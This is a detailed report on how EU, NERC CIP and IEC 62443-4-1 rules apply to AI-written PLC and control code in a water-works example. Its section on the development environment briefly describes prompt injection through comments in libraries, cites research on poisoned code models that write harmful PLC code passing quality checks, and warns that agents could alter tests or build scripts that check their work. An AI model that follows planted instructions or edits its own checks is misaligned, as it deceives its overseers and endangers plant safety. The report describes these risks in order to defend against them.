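Part 2-1 sets requirements for the asset owner's security programme. Its 2024 edition covers, among other things, equipment inventory, configuration settings, change control, user access and incident handling. The water utility should therefore know which version of the dosing logic is in the PLC, who changed it and who allowed the change. Part 2-1 also covers the reporting script once the script connects to the control system. But neither part contains rules for writing and reviewing a control program that are comparable to those in part 4-1.

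This division suits an integrator who connects function blocks that a supplier has already tested. It works much less well when an assistant generates several hundred lines of new ST, because that is effectively software development. A utility can address this by contractually requiring the integrator to follow the relevant requirements of part 4-1 for its application code. If the integrator starts selling its dosing routine as a library to other water works, it becomes a product supplier, and part 4-1 applies to the library even without a contract clause.

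### What the Cyber Resilience Act counts as a product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements" that a company supplies on the EU market in the course of business. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) break this into three conditions. The product must be hardware or software, someone must make it available on the market, and its intended or foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect connection to another device or network. The Act does not cover a dishwasher that has firmware but cannot connect to anything. A PLC easily meets the third condition, and the Commission's examples of a connection include the industrial network between a sensor and a PLC. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software to machine builders, lists PLC software embedded in hardware as covered.

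The web server is part of the PLC, and would be even if customers had to download it separately. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats any software that a device needs for its operation or configuration as part of the same product, however it is delivered. One of its examples is a network printer whose drivers are on the manufacturer's website.

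The reporting script is outside the Act because the utility wrote it for its own use and never placed it on the market. According to the Act's preamble, software that a public administration develops or modifies exclusively for itself is outside the Act for the same reason. The exemption also covers a coding assistant that a supplier builds only for its own developers.

The dosing logic is harder to classify because its status depends on how the integrator sells it. If the integrator builds a complete dosing unit from a PLC, a pump and a program, the unit is a new product. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of the Commission's final guidance, explains that an integrator who assembles components into a new product for the market counts as its manufacturer. The integrator then has all of a manufacturer's duties under the Act. The unit may also be machinery, and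 the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has its own requirements for protecting control systems against corruption. According to the European Commission, complying with one of these laws does not automatically satisfy the other.

Often, however, the integrator delivers only a program for a PLC that the utility already owns. There are good arguments for treating this program as a product too. In its draft guidance, the European Commission counts source code as software whether or not it has been compiled, and notes that a product may be a single unit or one of a series. The Act also has a special rule for tailor-made products that lets the manufacturer and a business customer agree on a configuration that is not secure by default. A program is therefore not exempt just because it was written for one plant. But the integrator can argue that it sells engineering work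 on the customer's own system and places nothing on the market.

The integrator might also become responsible by modifying the PLC, because anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. According to Orrick, a software update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly changes its cybersecurity risk, or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements. Loading a dosing program probably meets none of these tests, because customers buy PLCs to program them. Replacing part of the firmware would be more likely to meet one.

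If the utility's own engineers had written the same dosing logic, the Act would not apply to it, although the risk to the water would be the same. The utility and the integrator would benefit from agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on whether they regard the program as a product and who will keep its technical documentation.

### What the Act requires, and who checks

The Act has no separate requirements for AI-written code. Its makers wanted requirements that do not depend on the technology, so the supplier has the same duties for the web server whether a person or a model wrote it. The supplier must assess the product's cybersecurity risks across its design, development, production and maintenance. The European Commission expects suppliers of products for critical infrastructure to consider attackers who work for states, which suppliers of products for private homes may not need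 to do.

The Act requires a product to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer places it on the market. The product may still have unknown ones, so a supplier that tests its AI-generated web server poorly has an advantage over one that tests it well, because it will know of fewer flaws. The Act limits this advantage by requiring effective and regular tests throughout the support period. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, manufacturers cannot just repeat the same tests and must review whether new threats call for new ones.

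The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless they are likely to use it for less time. Five years looks too short for most PLCs, which usually stay in service much longer. If a requirement is incompatible with the nature of a product, the manufacturer must document this, assess the risk and reduce it in another way.

The Act puts products into a default class, two classes of "important" products and a class of "critical" ones. Its effect on the PLC's assessment is considerable, as the certification company exida's *Why PLCs Are Not Hardware Security Boxes Under the EU CRA* sets out:

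| Class | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|
| Default | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | The manufacturer, if it follows a harmonised standard |
| Important, class II | An independent body |
| Critical | An independent body |

An ordinary PLC appears to belong in the default class of the Cyber Resilience Act. A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features that serve its intended purpose, and not on its components. An operating system is an important product, for example, but containing one does not make a PLC an important product. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025), a presentation by the European standards bodies, lists the industrial products that need their own standards because the Act treats them as important. Class I includes virtual private network products, network management systems, systems for collecting security events, network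 interfaces, routers and switches, and class II includes firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The presentation names PLCs as operational technology but does not include them in this list.

exida takes the opposite view and considers many PLCs more likely to be important products. It does not say which of the Act's categories they would fit. The Commission's original proposal of 2022 did list PLCs and other industrial control systems in the higher classes, but the legislators removed them from the final text, and that history may explain some of the confusion. A PLC sold mainly as a firewall or a router could still be an important product. Otherwise the default class is the better reading.

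The supplier can therefore assess its own PLC, including the AI-written web server, and put the CE mark on it without anyone outside the company examining the firmware. A utility that wants an independent examination has to ask for one. It can do so because the European Union allows any buyer, public or private, to set stricter requirements than the Act for the products it buys or uses.

### Dates, and the delay to the standards

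The Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. These dates have not changed, but the timetable for the harmonised standards changed in 2026. These are European standards that give a manufacturer a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has listed them in its Official Journal. IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a Commission decision of 10 November 2026 extended the deadlines for all product-specific standards, and for some general ones, by three months. The deadline for the product-specific standards moved from the end of October 2026 to the end of January 2027, less than eleven months before manufacturers must comply with the main duties.

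The delay is most serious for makers of class I products, who need a harmonised standard to self-assess. A PLC maker in the default class can go ahead without one, but it must document how it meets each requirement.

Many PLC makers had hoped that IEC 62443 would give their products a legal presumption of compliance. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 plans included European versions of part 4-1 and part 4-2, which covers the security functions of components, as candidates for the Official Journal. In November 2026, IBF Solutions thought the EU was unlikely to list either of them, even with the amendments now in preparation. If neither is listed, a certificate for part 4-1 would still be useful evidence of how a supplier works, but it would not give the supplier's PLC that presumption.

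The Act applies to each individual unit a manufacturer places on the market. A PLC designed in 2020 must comply if the supplier first sells that unit in 2028, but it may not need a redesign if the risk assessment shows that its existing protection is adequate. Units placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Because control systems stay in service for so long, water works will be running exempt PLCs well into the 2030s.

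A firmware update in 2029 that adds a web server to such an older PLC could well be a substantial modification, since it gives attackers a new way in. The Commission's documents differ on whether the whole PLC would then have to comply. In one FAQ example, a manufacturer adds a major new function to an old smart TV and has to bring the TV into compliance. According to Orrick, the final guidance of July 2026 does not require bringing the entire older product into compliance. The guidance is more recent and more considered, but the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes it as non-binding, so the courts may decide otherwise.

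### Reporting an exploited vulnerability

A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives the deadlines. If the PLC supplier learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that intruders have used a flaw in the web server to enter a customer's plant, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month.

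The supplier submits all of this once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the national computer security response team in the country where the supplier has its main establishment and normally, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes the report on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold, though it may delay this in exceptional cases.

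This duty also covers products that the supplier sold before December 2027, so it already applies to the PLC in the water works. It does not apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited. The utility has no reporting duty under the Act because it is not the manufacturer, but the integrator would have one if its dosing unit counted as a product.

Three days is a short time to find which other products contain the same flaw. If the supplier's developers used one assistant for several products, it may have written the same mistake into each with slightly different code, and a search for identical code would miss some instances. With a record of which model wrote which files, the supplier would at least know where to look.

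### Operators under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers essential and important organisations. According to the preamble to the CRA, it does not directly set mandatory requirements for the security of the products they use. Its sectors include drinking water supply, energy, transport and waste water, and it generally applies to organisations of medium size and above. Member states implement it through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

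The directive requires these organisations to manage their cybersecurity risks with proportionate measures. These must cover, among other things, supply chain security and security in acquiring, developing and maintaining systems. Management must approve the measures and oversee their implementation. For a significant incident, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification.

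Among the European rules, only NIS2 affects all four pieces of code in the water works. The utility must consider the risk from its PLC supplier and its integrator, and it must manage the development of its own script. But the directive contains no test that a program must pass. An inspector can ask how the utility satisfied itself that the dosing logic was sound. The utility must have an answer, but its form is largely up to the utility unless national law is more specific. Member states can also require operators to use products that meet stricter requirements than the CRA's.

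### The North American grid

No direct counterpart to NIS2 or the CRA covers American water works, but operators of North America's high-voltage electricity grid must follow detailed mandatory rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules, a series called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), and in the United States a federal regulator approves them. An operator first sorts its systems by high, medium or low impact on the grid, and higher-impact systems must meet stricter rules.

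CIP-010 governs configuration changes. Under CIP-010-4, the operator of a high-impact or medium-impact system must keep a baseline record of each system's firmware or operating system, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The operator must authorise and document every change that departs from the baseline, update the record within 30 days, and check that the change has not weakened the security controls that other CIP standards require. For high-impact systems, the operator must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible, in a test environment or in the live system in a way that limits harm.

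If an engineer at a large control centre has an LLM write a script that runs on the operators' servers, the script counts as custom software under NERC's CIP-010 standard. The operator must record it, authorise it and check how it affects the security controls. CIP-010 also requires operators to verify the source and integrity of software before installing it, where the source provides a way to do so. This requirement doesn't apply to the script, because it covers only firmware, operating systems, commercial or open-source software and patches. Verification wouldn't catch a faulty limit in the script anyway, since it would show only that nobody had altered the script on its way to the server. NERC has since revised CIP-010 to deal with virtual machines, so an operator needs to check which version applies to it.

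CIP-013 requires operators to have a plan for managing supply chain security risks when they buy equipment and software for high-impact and medium-impact systems. They do not have to renegotiate existing contracts. The plan must cover, among other things, how vendors will tell the operator about incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the operator will verify that software is authentic, and how the two will control remote access. None of these topics requires a vendor to disclose that an LLM wrote part of its firmware, but an operator can add that question to its plan.

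### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies warn that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A reader who sees only this warning might take it as advice against letting an LLM write the code for the high-level trip.

The agencies' reasons show that they were thinking of a model that gives answers while the plant is running. They point out that AI can make up plausible but false information, which operators might then act on, and that automated decisions may change over time. The trip, however, is a fixed program. Given the same inputs and stored values, it does the same thing every time, and engineers can examine and test it before anyone fills the tank.

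The difference is not always clear. If the model chose the level at which the valve closes, and the engineer accepted that figure without checking it against the tank's drawings, the model in effect made a safety decision several months in advance. GPT-5 got a few alarm settings wrong in the ABB study, so this is a realistic concern. The agencies do not discuss this case.

The guidance comes closest to addressing AI-written code in two short passages. One predicts that vendors will sell devices with AI that can engineer and modify control logic. The other recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene wherever AI is "actively updating control logic". That advice would cover an agent that loads revised logic into a running PLC, but not an integrator who drafts the dosing logic with an assistant and loads it weeks later. The guidance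 makes no recommendations on how to review, analyse or test code that a model wrote.

The guidance is also voluntary. It urges owners to ask vendors how their products use AI and where the models run. If the utility asked its PLC supplier those questions, the supplier could truthfully answer that the PLC contains no AI, without mentioning that a model wrote the web server. To find that out, the utility would have to ask how the supplier uses AI in development.

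The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An ordinary control program does not become an AI system just because an AI system wrote it.

Some of the agencies' advice still transfers easily to coding assistants. They recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. If the integrator's agent edits the PLC project under the engineer's account, the utility cannot later tell the agent's changes from the engineer's.

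## Applying the IEC 62443 development lifecycle to AI-written code

IEC 62443-4-1 has the most detailed rules on how to write secure code for control products. It applies to the product supplier, and to an integrator only if a contract requires it. The IEC published it in 2018, before LLMs could write usable programs, and that edition has no AI-specific requirements. The standard grew out of earlier certification criteria, which drew on sources including Microsoft's security development lifecycle, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 and the aircraft software standard DO-178B.

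IEC 62443-4-1 groups 47 requirements into eight practices:

| Practice | Requirements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security management | SM-1 to SM-13 | The development process, its people and tools, and components from outside |
| 2. Specification of security requirements | SR-1 to SR-5 | The product's expected surroundings, the threats to it and the protection it needs |
| 3. Secure by design | SD-1 to SD-4 | The product's architecture |
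| 4. Secure implementation | SI-1 and SI-2 | Review of the code, and coding standards |
| 5. Security verification and validation testing | SVV-1 to SVV-5 | Security tests and the independence of the testers |
| 6. Management of security-related issues | DM-1 to DM-6 | Reports of flaws, and what the supplier does about them |
| 7. Security update management | SUM-1 to SUM-5 | Testing, documenting and delivering patches |
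| 8. Security guidelines | SG-1 to SG-7 | Instructions for installing, running and disposing of the product securely |

The standard's wording is general, and developers find it hard to apply. Moyón, Méndez and colleagues (2021), in *Using Process Models to understand Security Standards*, redrew the standard as flow charts and showed them to 16 practitioners at Siemens. Fourteen said they understood the charts better than the text, and three still wanted to know what the required documents should contain. For AI-written code, a supplier and its auditor have to work out what evidence would satisfy each requirement. The web server in the water works' PLC, which the supplier's developers drafted with an LLM, is a good test case.

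### Security management

*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) paraphrases SM-1 as requiring a process for developing, maintaining and supporting the product that is consistent with commonly accepted practice. Other SM requirements cover who is responsible for what (SM-2), whether those people have enough security expertise (SM-4), and whether someone checks that the team followed the process (SM-12).

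Coding assistants make expertise harder to judge, because a developer who could not have written a web server in C can now produce one that looks professional. The supplier needs a rule on who may approve each kind of generated code, based on what that person can critically review. It should keep the rule on file for auditors, along with training records for the approvers, a list of approved models and versions, and a list of the kinds of code that developers may not generate, such as cryptography.

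The developers may not follow the written rules. One system architect told Moyón's team, "I have not seen a process that is being followed". An auditor should pick a few recent changes to the web server and trace each one through the required steps.

### What the assistant may read, send out and change

SM-7 requires procedural and technical controls to protect the development environment. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a Linux Foundation project that maintains a version of Linux for industrial products, publishes its records for the standard. Its *Secure Development Process* covers security during development, production and delivery separately.

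Before coding assistants, SM-7 was largely about who could log in and change the code. An assistant reads files and often sends them to a model on another company's servers, and an agent can also edit files and run commands. The supplier has to limit all of these abilities.

An agent normally has the same access as the engineer who starts it. It may be able to read passwords in configuration files, customers' confidential documents, and the private firmware-signing keys that SM-8 requires the supplier to protect. An attacker can also put instructions in text the agent reads, such as a comment in a downloaded library, and the model may follow them. This is called prompt injection. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a position paper from the International Society of Automation, the main developer of IEC 62443, lists it among the new attacks on AI systems. The safest arrangement is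 to give the agent a copy of only the files it needs, on a machine that holds no keys.

With a hosted model, anything the assistant reads may leave the company. For the web server, that could include the threat model and the list of unfixed flaws, which would both help an attacker. The supplier needs to know what the provider stores, for how long, and whether it uses the material for training. Licence terms can also restrict what developers may enter. ISA (2025) prohibits putting its standards into AI tools, so a supplier that bought ISA's edition of part 4-1 cannot paste the clauses into a prompt and has to write its own coding rules.

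CIP's rules for human contributors are a good model for an AI agent's write access. CIP says anyone may propose a change, but only a few members can merge one into the official code. An agent could likewise write to a separate copy of the code, from which a person merges the changes. It should not be able to alter anything that checks its work, such as tests, build scripts and analysis tool settings, and it should have no connection to a controller in a working plant.

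An auditor should look for these limits in the actual configuration of the assistant and the network, not just in a policy. The file should also contain the contract terms with the model provider, a description of the data sent to the provider, and evidence that the agent has its own user account. CIP records its assumption that the outside developers whose work it uses protect their own environments, and notes that any security hole there would affect CIP directly. A supplier should record the same assumption about its model provider, whose training process it cannot inspect.

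### Is the model a tool, a supplier or a source of components?

SM-9 requires the supplier to manage the security risks of components from outside the company. The 2018 edition defines a component as one of the parts that make up a product or system. No part of the LLM goes into the PLC, so the LLM is a development tool and falls under SM-7 instead of SM-9.

Although the generated code goes into the PLC, it makes little sense to treat it as the model provider's component. Under SM-10, an outside company that develops a component specifically for the supplier must follow part 4-1 if the component could affect security. A model provider could not do this for code that its model writes on request, because it does not know the product's threats and does not test or maintain the code. The supplier therefore has to treat the generated code as its own. This is also the stricter reading, because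 the supplier's own code must go through implementation review and meet the supplier's coding standards.

If an assistant adds an open-source library to the web server, SM-9 applies just as if a developer had chosen it, but the developer may not notice the addition. Code that the model reproduces from its training data is harder to deal with. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) points out that an LLM may directly reuse existing code with known vulnerabilities. The copy has no name or version number, so when the original project publishes a fix, the supplier has no reason to think the fix concerns its product. Software that compares new code with public code can find some of these copies. An auditor should find the results of that comparison and a list of every library with its version and the person who approved it.

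A product supplier's choice of model provider affects security. *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a poisoned code model, one whose training someone has tampered with, can write harmful PLC code that passes quality checks. The product supplier should therefore use only models whose origin it can establish, and avoid versions that unknown parties have trained further. It should also check that any model file it downloads is identical to the one the maker published.

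The supplier should also pin the model, which means using one exact version until someone approves a change. Otherwise the provider may replace the model while keeping its name. Pinning means that developers use the same model the supplier tested in its trials, but it does not make a poisoned model safe. Since quality checks may not reveal deliberate tampering, the supplier also needs reviewers and tests that do not depend on that model.

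### The generation record

If a model version later turns out to be bad, the supplier has to find all the code that version wrote. This requires a generation record, a log of the model, version, instructions and reviewer for each piece of code. Part 4-1 doesn't mention such a record, but its general requirements for a controlled process (SM-1) and for checking that the team followed it (SM-12) are a reasonable basis for one.

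The record should include the standing instructions the tool adds to every request, the files the model could read, and the code as the model first wrote it. Storing only the instructions is not enough because the same instructions can produce different code the next day, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time an investigator wants to repeat the request.

If a generation record is complete and nobody can alter it, it can prove which model wrote a file, what information the model had, and who accepted the result. The 2018 edition defines an audit log as an event log that needs stronger protection than usual, and says its purpose is to stop people denying responsibility for an action. A generation record should meet the same definition, so neither the developers nor the agents whose work it covers should be able to edit it.

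The record cannot prove that the code is correct or that the reviewer read it. An approval 40 seconds after the model produced 600 lines would suggest that the reviewer did not. The record also cannot prove that a file contains no AI-written code, because a developer can copy a function from a chatbot in a browser without leaving a trace in the supplier's systems. It does not establish why the code is written the way it is, either. A model can write an explanation on request, but that explanation is also generated text, which a reviewer has to check against the code.

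### Requirements and design

Practice 2 begins with the product's security context (SR-1), meaning the protection its surroundings will provide. The supplier then models the threats (SR-2), writes security requirements (SR-3 and SR-4) and reviews them (SR-5).

Vague requirements are riskier when an AI assistant writes the code. If the web server's specification says only that maintenance staff can change settings from a browser, the generated code may let anyone who can open the page change them. An experienced developer might have added a login check without being told. The team must therefore specify which accounts may change which settings and how the server must handle requests without a valid login. An auditor should be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. If an AI model drafted the threat model, the file should show what the reviewers changed,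 and a draft that passed review without corrections should be examined more closely.

Practice 3 covers design principles, and its requirement SD-2 calls for defence in depth, which means several layers of protection in case one fails. The 2018 edition's definition adds that a layer should not fail in the same way as the others. If one model writes both the web server's login check and the filter that should catch malicious requests when that check fails, it may make the same wrong assumption in both, and the two layers could then fail in the same way. The supplier can reduce this risk by using an established library for one of the layers or by having a developer write it without the model.

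Generated code can also contain design decisions that nobody on the team made, such as an extra diagnostic page or a second open network port. The design review (SD-3) would miss these if reviewers looked only at the original design. Reviewers should also list the finished server's interfaces, compare that list with the approved one, and keep both on file.

### Implementation review and coding standards

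A coding assistant puts the most strain on the two requirements in Practice 4. SI-1 requires a review of the implementation, and SI-2 requires secure coding standards. The certification criteria that preceded the standard, the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *Security Development Lifecycle Assessment* (2014), included code reviews, static analysis and module testing.

A reviewer who does not understand a piece of code normally asks its author, but the developer who submitted generated code may know no more than the reviewer does. A team that plans its reviews around what developers can type in a week will also fall behind once an assistant produces that much in an afternoon. The supplier can limit the size of each change and require developers to be able to explain every change they submit, though this will use up part of the time the assistant saved. *Large Language Models as a (Bad)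 Security Norm* also predicts extra work for senior developers, who have to guide colleagues when the model's answers are poor.

Coding standards list constructs that developers must avoid, such as older functions that have safer replacements. A model may still use these functions because it has learned from much old code. Including the coding standard in the model's instructions helps but does not guarantee compliance, so the team also needs an automatic check. If a contract extends part 4-1 to an integrator's dosing logic, the integrator needs a coding standard for Structured Text, since rules written for C won't cover timers or the order in which a scan updates its outputs.

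An auditor should find the coding standard, the instructions the developers gave the model, the analysis reports, and a review record that identifies the exact version of the code, every finding and how the team resolved it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* warns that if a product needs independent assessment, the assessor may refuse or delay certification because of known flaws that the supplier missed.

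### Independence of testers

Practice 5 requires tests of the security requirements (SVV-1), tests of the defences against threats in the threat model (SVV-2), vulnerability testing (SVV-3) and penetration testing (SVV-4), in which testers attack the product as an intruder would. Depending on the test, SVV-5 may require the tester to be a different person from the developer, or to work in a different department or organisation.

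Independent testing is useful because a different person may understand the requirement differently and notice a mistake. But if a developer asks a model to write the web server, and a tester in another department asks the same model to write the tests, they can satisfy SVV-5 and the code and tests can still share a misunderstanding. For example, if the server must lock an account after five failed logins, and the model takes this to mean five failures within one session, an attacker could avoid the lockout by opening a new session after every fourth attempt. The generated test would use a single session, so the server would pass.

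Testers should therefore work from the requirements without seeing the generated code, and use a different model from the one that wrote it, or none. For the most important functions, a person should work out the expected results by hand. Doing so would also guard against plain errors in model-written tests, which rejected a correct program in nearly half the cases in the CycleBench pilot. The test file should record who or what wrote each test, which document it was based on, and whom the tester reports to.

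### Flaws, updates and instructions

Practice 6 requires the supplier to receive, review, assess, address and disclose reported flaws, and to periodically review how well this process works. When a flaw is in AI-written code, the supplier can use the generation record to find all the code that the same model version wrote from similar instructions, and check it for the same mistake. An auditor should find the results in the file on the flaw, even if the search found nothing.

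Under practice 7, the supplier must test security updates, document them and deliver them in good time. An AI assistant can draft a patch in minutes, but when asked to correct one function it may also rewrite others. For a PLC in a waterworks, every unnecessary change adds to the testing the utility must do before it can install the patch. The update record should therefore show exactly which lines changed and explain any change the fix did not need. The team also has to repeat the earlier tests. Ten years after release, the developers will probably have to write patches without the original model, so they need documentation that people can follow.

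Practice 8 requires instructions for installing, configuring, operating and disposing of the product securely, and SG-7 requires a review of this documentation. An AI-generated manual can describe a security setting that the product's web server lacks, or leave out one of its accounts. The reviewer should carry out each step on a real device and keep a record for the auditor.

### The European amendment and the second edition

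The March 2026 draft amendment (SIST edition) would align part 4-1 with the Cyber Resilience Act. It would add security risk management as the second practice in the sequence and revise the requirements for implementation review and coding standards. It also defines four security test grades, STG-1 to STG-4. Each grade is a set of test modules that specify a test's aim, method and pass criteria. If a model wrote the product, pass criteria set outside the project would make the tests less likely to reflect the model's misunderstandings.

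The draft drops the term "externally provided component" and adds "third-party component", which includes components that an outside company develops specially for the supplier. It also deletes the requirement for these custom components (SM-10). A third party can be another legal entity in the same corporation. If a corporation's central software company uses an assistant to write a communication library for its PLC subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to treat the library as a third-party component. Code that a supplier generates with an assistant would still count as its own, because the definition covers only components that a third party both develops and maintains. A new requirement that products be secure by default (SD-5) should help with the insecure defaults that models often copy.

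The draft's list of main changes and its revised definitions do not mention AI, but a supplier could use the new risk-management practice to assess the risks of its coding assistants.

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, collected comments on the draft amendment to EN IEC 62443-4-1 until 5 June 2026. iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry, still lists the amendment as a draft, and IBF Solutions said in November that it was in preparation. Once it is available, national bodies would have 12 months to publish it and, under the current proposal, 36 months to withdraw conflicting standards. The 2018 requirements will therefore remain in use for some time.

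The IEC is separately working on a second edition of part 4-1. BSI, the British standards body, released a draft for comment in October 2025 as *BS EN IEC 62443-4-1 Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025). Belliardi still listed the edition as in progress in May 2026. In *The CRA Timeline* (2026), exida expects the new edition and a harmonised European version to appear between late 2026 and early 2028. Whether the second edition will mention AI remains open until the IEC publishes the final text.

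### NIST's Secure Software Development Framework

American suppliers often work from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which applies to software of any kind. Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218* reproduces its main content, a table of practices and tasks with examples and references to other standards. The SSDF overlaps heavily with part 4-1, and the *Secure Development Lifecycle (SDL) Standards Map* (2023) from Wind River, which makes operating systems for embedded devices, sets the two side by side. For example, the SSDF's practice on development environments refers to SM-7. That practice, reproduced in *PO.5*, includes a task to secure the computers that developers, testers and builders use. This task is more important when an agent runs on a developer's laptop.

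The SSDF is more helpful for AI-written code in one respect, because it includes tasks for configuring development tools to produce evidence of secure practices and for keeping data on the origin of each release's components. A supplier that performs both tasks already has much of the system it needs for a generation record.

In 2024 NIST added an AI profile, SP 800-218A, mainly for companies that develop AI models or build them into their products, rather than for those that use AI to write code. For a PLC supplier, the most relevant part is the advice to check the integrity and origin of acquired models before using them. This helps with the risk of poisoned models but not with reviewing an AI-written web server.

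NIST also published a draft of SSDF version 1.2 in December 2025. According to Open Security Architecture's *Secure Development Lifecycle*, it adds practices for continuous improvement and for delivering updates safely. Part 4-1 has covered both since 2018, in SM-13 and practice 7.

### What a certificate attests

The IEC writes standards but leaves certification to independent bodies, many of which work under ISASecure, a scheme run by an industry consortium, the ISA Security Compliance Institute. IECEE, the IEC's international certification system, has also covered part 4-1 since June 2018 (IECEE, *IEC 62443-4-1:2018*, 2018).

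Under the ISA Security Compliance Institute's *ISASecure certification scheme* (2020), a process certificate covers a named development organisation and one version of its documented process. The certifying laboratory checks the process against the requirements, then looks at sample documents, such as threat models and test results, to see whether the organisation follows it. If part of the process is in place but the organisation has not yet used it, the laboratory can issue a certificate for a limited time. The limited certificate lasts 12 months and the full one that must follow lasts 36 months, according to ISASecure's *SDLA-102 Baseline Errata* (2025).

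A supplier that has only just introduced a coding assistant may have good rules but no examples of their use. A buyer should ask which version of the process the certificate covers and whether that version mentions assistants. The laboratory keeps its findings confidential, so the buyer has to ask the supplier for the report.

*IEC 62443-4-2, the need to secure components*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that to get a component certified, a manufacturer must first pass the process assessment, and that the laboratory then examines documents from that component's development. Similar certificates exist for whole control systems. ISASecure also has a newer scheme for operating sites, in which the assessment starts with the asset owner's own risk analysis.

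None of these certificates establishes that a plant's control logic is correct. A certified PLC can run a dosing program that adds ten times too much chlorine, because the integrator writes that program after the laboratory has finished assessing the PLC. The site scheme assesses how the owner protects the control system, not whether the dose is right.

Even for product code, a buyer needs to read the details of an assessment. *CIP IEC-62443-4-1 Assessment Result* (Kumar, 2026) lists the outcome of an assessment of CIP that the certification company Bureau Veritas completed in August 2024. CIP passed 32 of the 41 requirements listed. The other nine are marked "NA", which means CIP does not meet them but a company using its software might. They include implementation review, coding standards and penetration testing. If the PLC supplier builds its firmware on CIP's Linux, it must still meet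 these requirements itself.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

Some argue that part 4-1 needs no additions for AI because its requirements apply to a product regardless of who or what wrote the code. On this view, a web server written by an LLM needs the same threat model, review and penetration tests as one written by a person. Belliardi, giving personal views and not those of the IEC committee, told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that AI in manufacturing still has to meet current security and safety standards. ISA's position paper calls IEC 62443 a flexible and comprehensive framework for current and future vulnerabilities, and ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI* presents the series as a foundation for securing control systems that use AI. CIP's experience gives the argument some support, because its Linux contains the work of many outside developers and it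 still passed most of its assessment.

Others want additional requirements, because assistants produce so much code, models change often, and the code has no author who can explain it. The same two sources also support this view. Belliardi also warned that machine learning systems may be impossible to audit, that incidents may not be reproducible, and that standards are missing for logging, audit support and recording the reasons for decisions. ISA's paper describes AI as immature, without a well-established assurance regime or clear standards. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* finds no widely adopted standard for screening training code for known vulnerabilities, and no binding international rules on the security of AI-generated code.

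Some general software frameworks have already added material on AI. In P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, *G.1.1 Organizational security requirements* extends a company's security requirements for its development infrastructure to "all AI models used". Version 1.1 of CIS's *Secure by Design*, a guide to assessing software security practices, has more specific guidance on AI than the previous version.

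The warnings from Belliardi and ISA are mainly about AI that operates in the plant. They apply less to a fixed program such as the web server, but they do apply to how the supplier produced it. The same instructions may produce different code the next time, and a model update changes the development process even if nobody edits the process document. The comparison with open source also has limits, because a volunteer can answer questions about a patch and normally writes at human speed.

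Part 4-1 is strict enough for an auditor to fail a supplier that releases generated code without review, but so general that two auditors might demand different evidence. Siemens practitioners found it hard to interpret even before AI was involved. It also doesn't specify whether a supplier must repeat its trials when a model changes, or whether developers and testers who use the same model count as independent. Without waiting for the second edition, a supplier can settle both points in its own process document, and a buyer can put them in the purchase contract along with a duty to keep a generation record.

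## Code review and static analysis

IEC 62443-4-1 requires suppliers to review their code and follow a coding standard, but it lets them choose the method. Before anyone runs a program, a static analyser can search it for known kinds of fault, and a person can read it and compare it with what the plant needs. The analyser takes little effort to run and applies the same checks to every line, so it makes sense to run it first and leave the reviewer more time to look for problems it cannot find.

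### An overflow in the dosing logic

Suppose the chlorine-dosing logic in the water works has a manual mode. An operator types how many seconds the pump should run, and the program converts the number to milliseconds:

`DoseTime := Setpoint * 1000;`

Both variables are 16-bit integers (`INT`), which hold values from -32,768 to 32,767. A setpoint of 30 gives 30,000 and works, but a setpoint of 33 gives 33,000, which doesn't fit. Common controllers keep only the lowest 16 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 65,536, so `DoseTime` becomes -32,536. The compiler accepts the line because the types match.

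A negative time tends to attract attention. *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 rules for control programs, includes negative timer values among the common causes of PLC faults. The error is harder to notice with a setpoint of 66 seconds, because 66,000 milliseconds wraps to 464. The pump runs for less than half a second while the screen still shows 66, and the water gets almost no chlorine.

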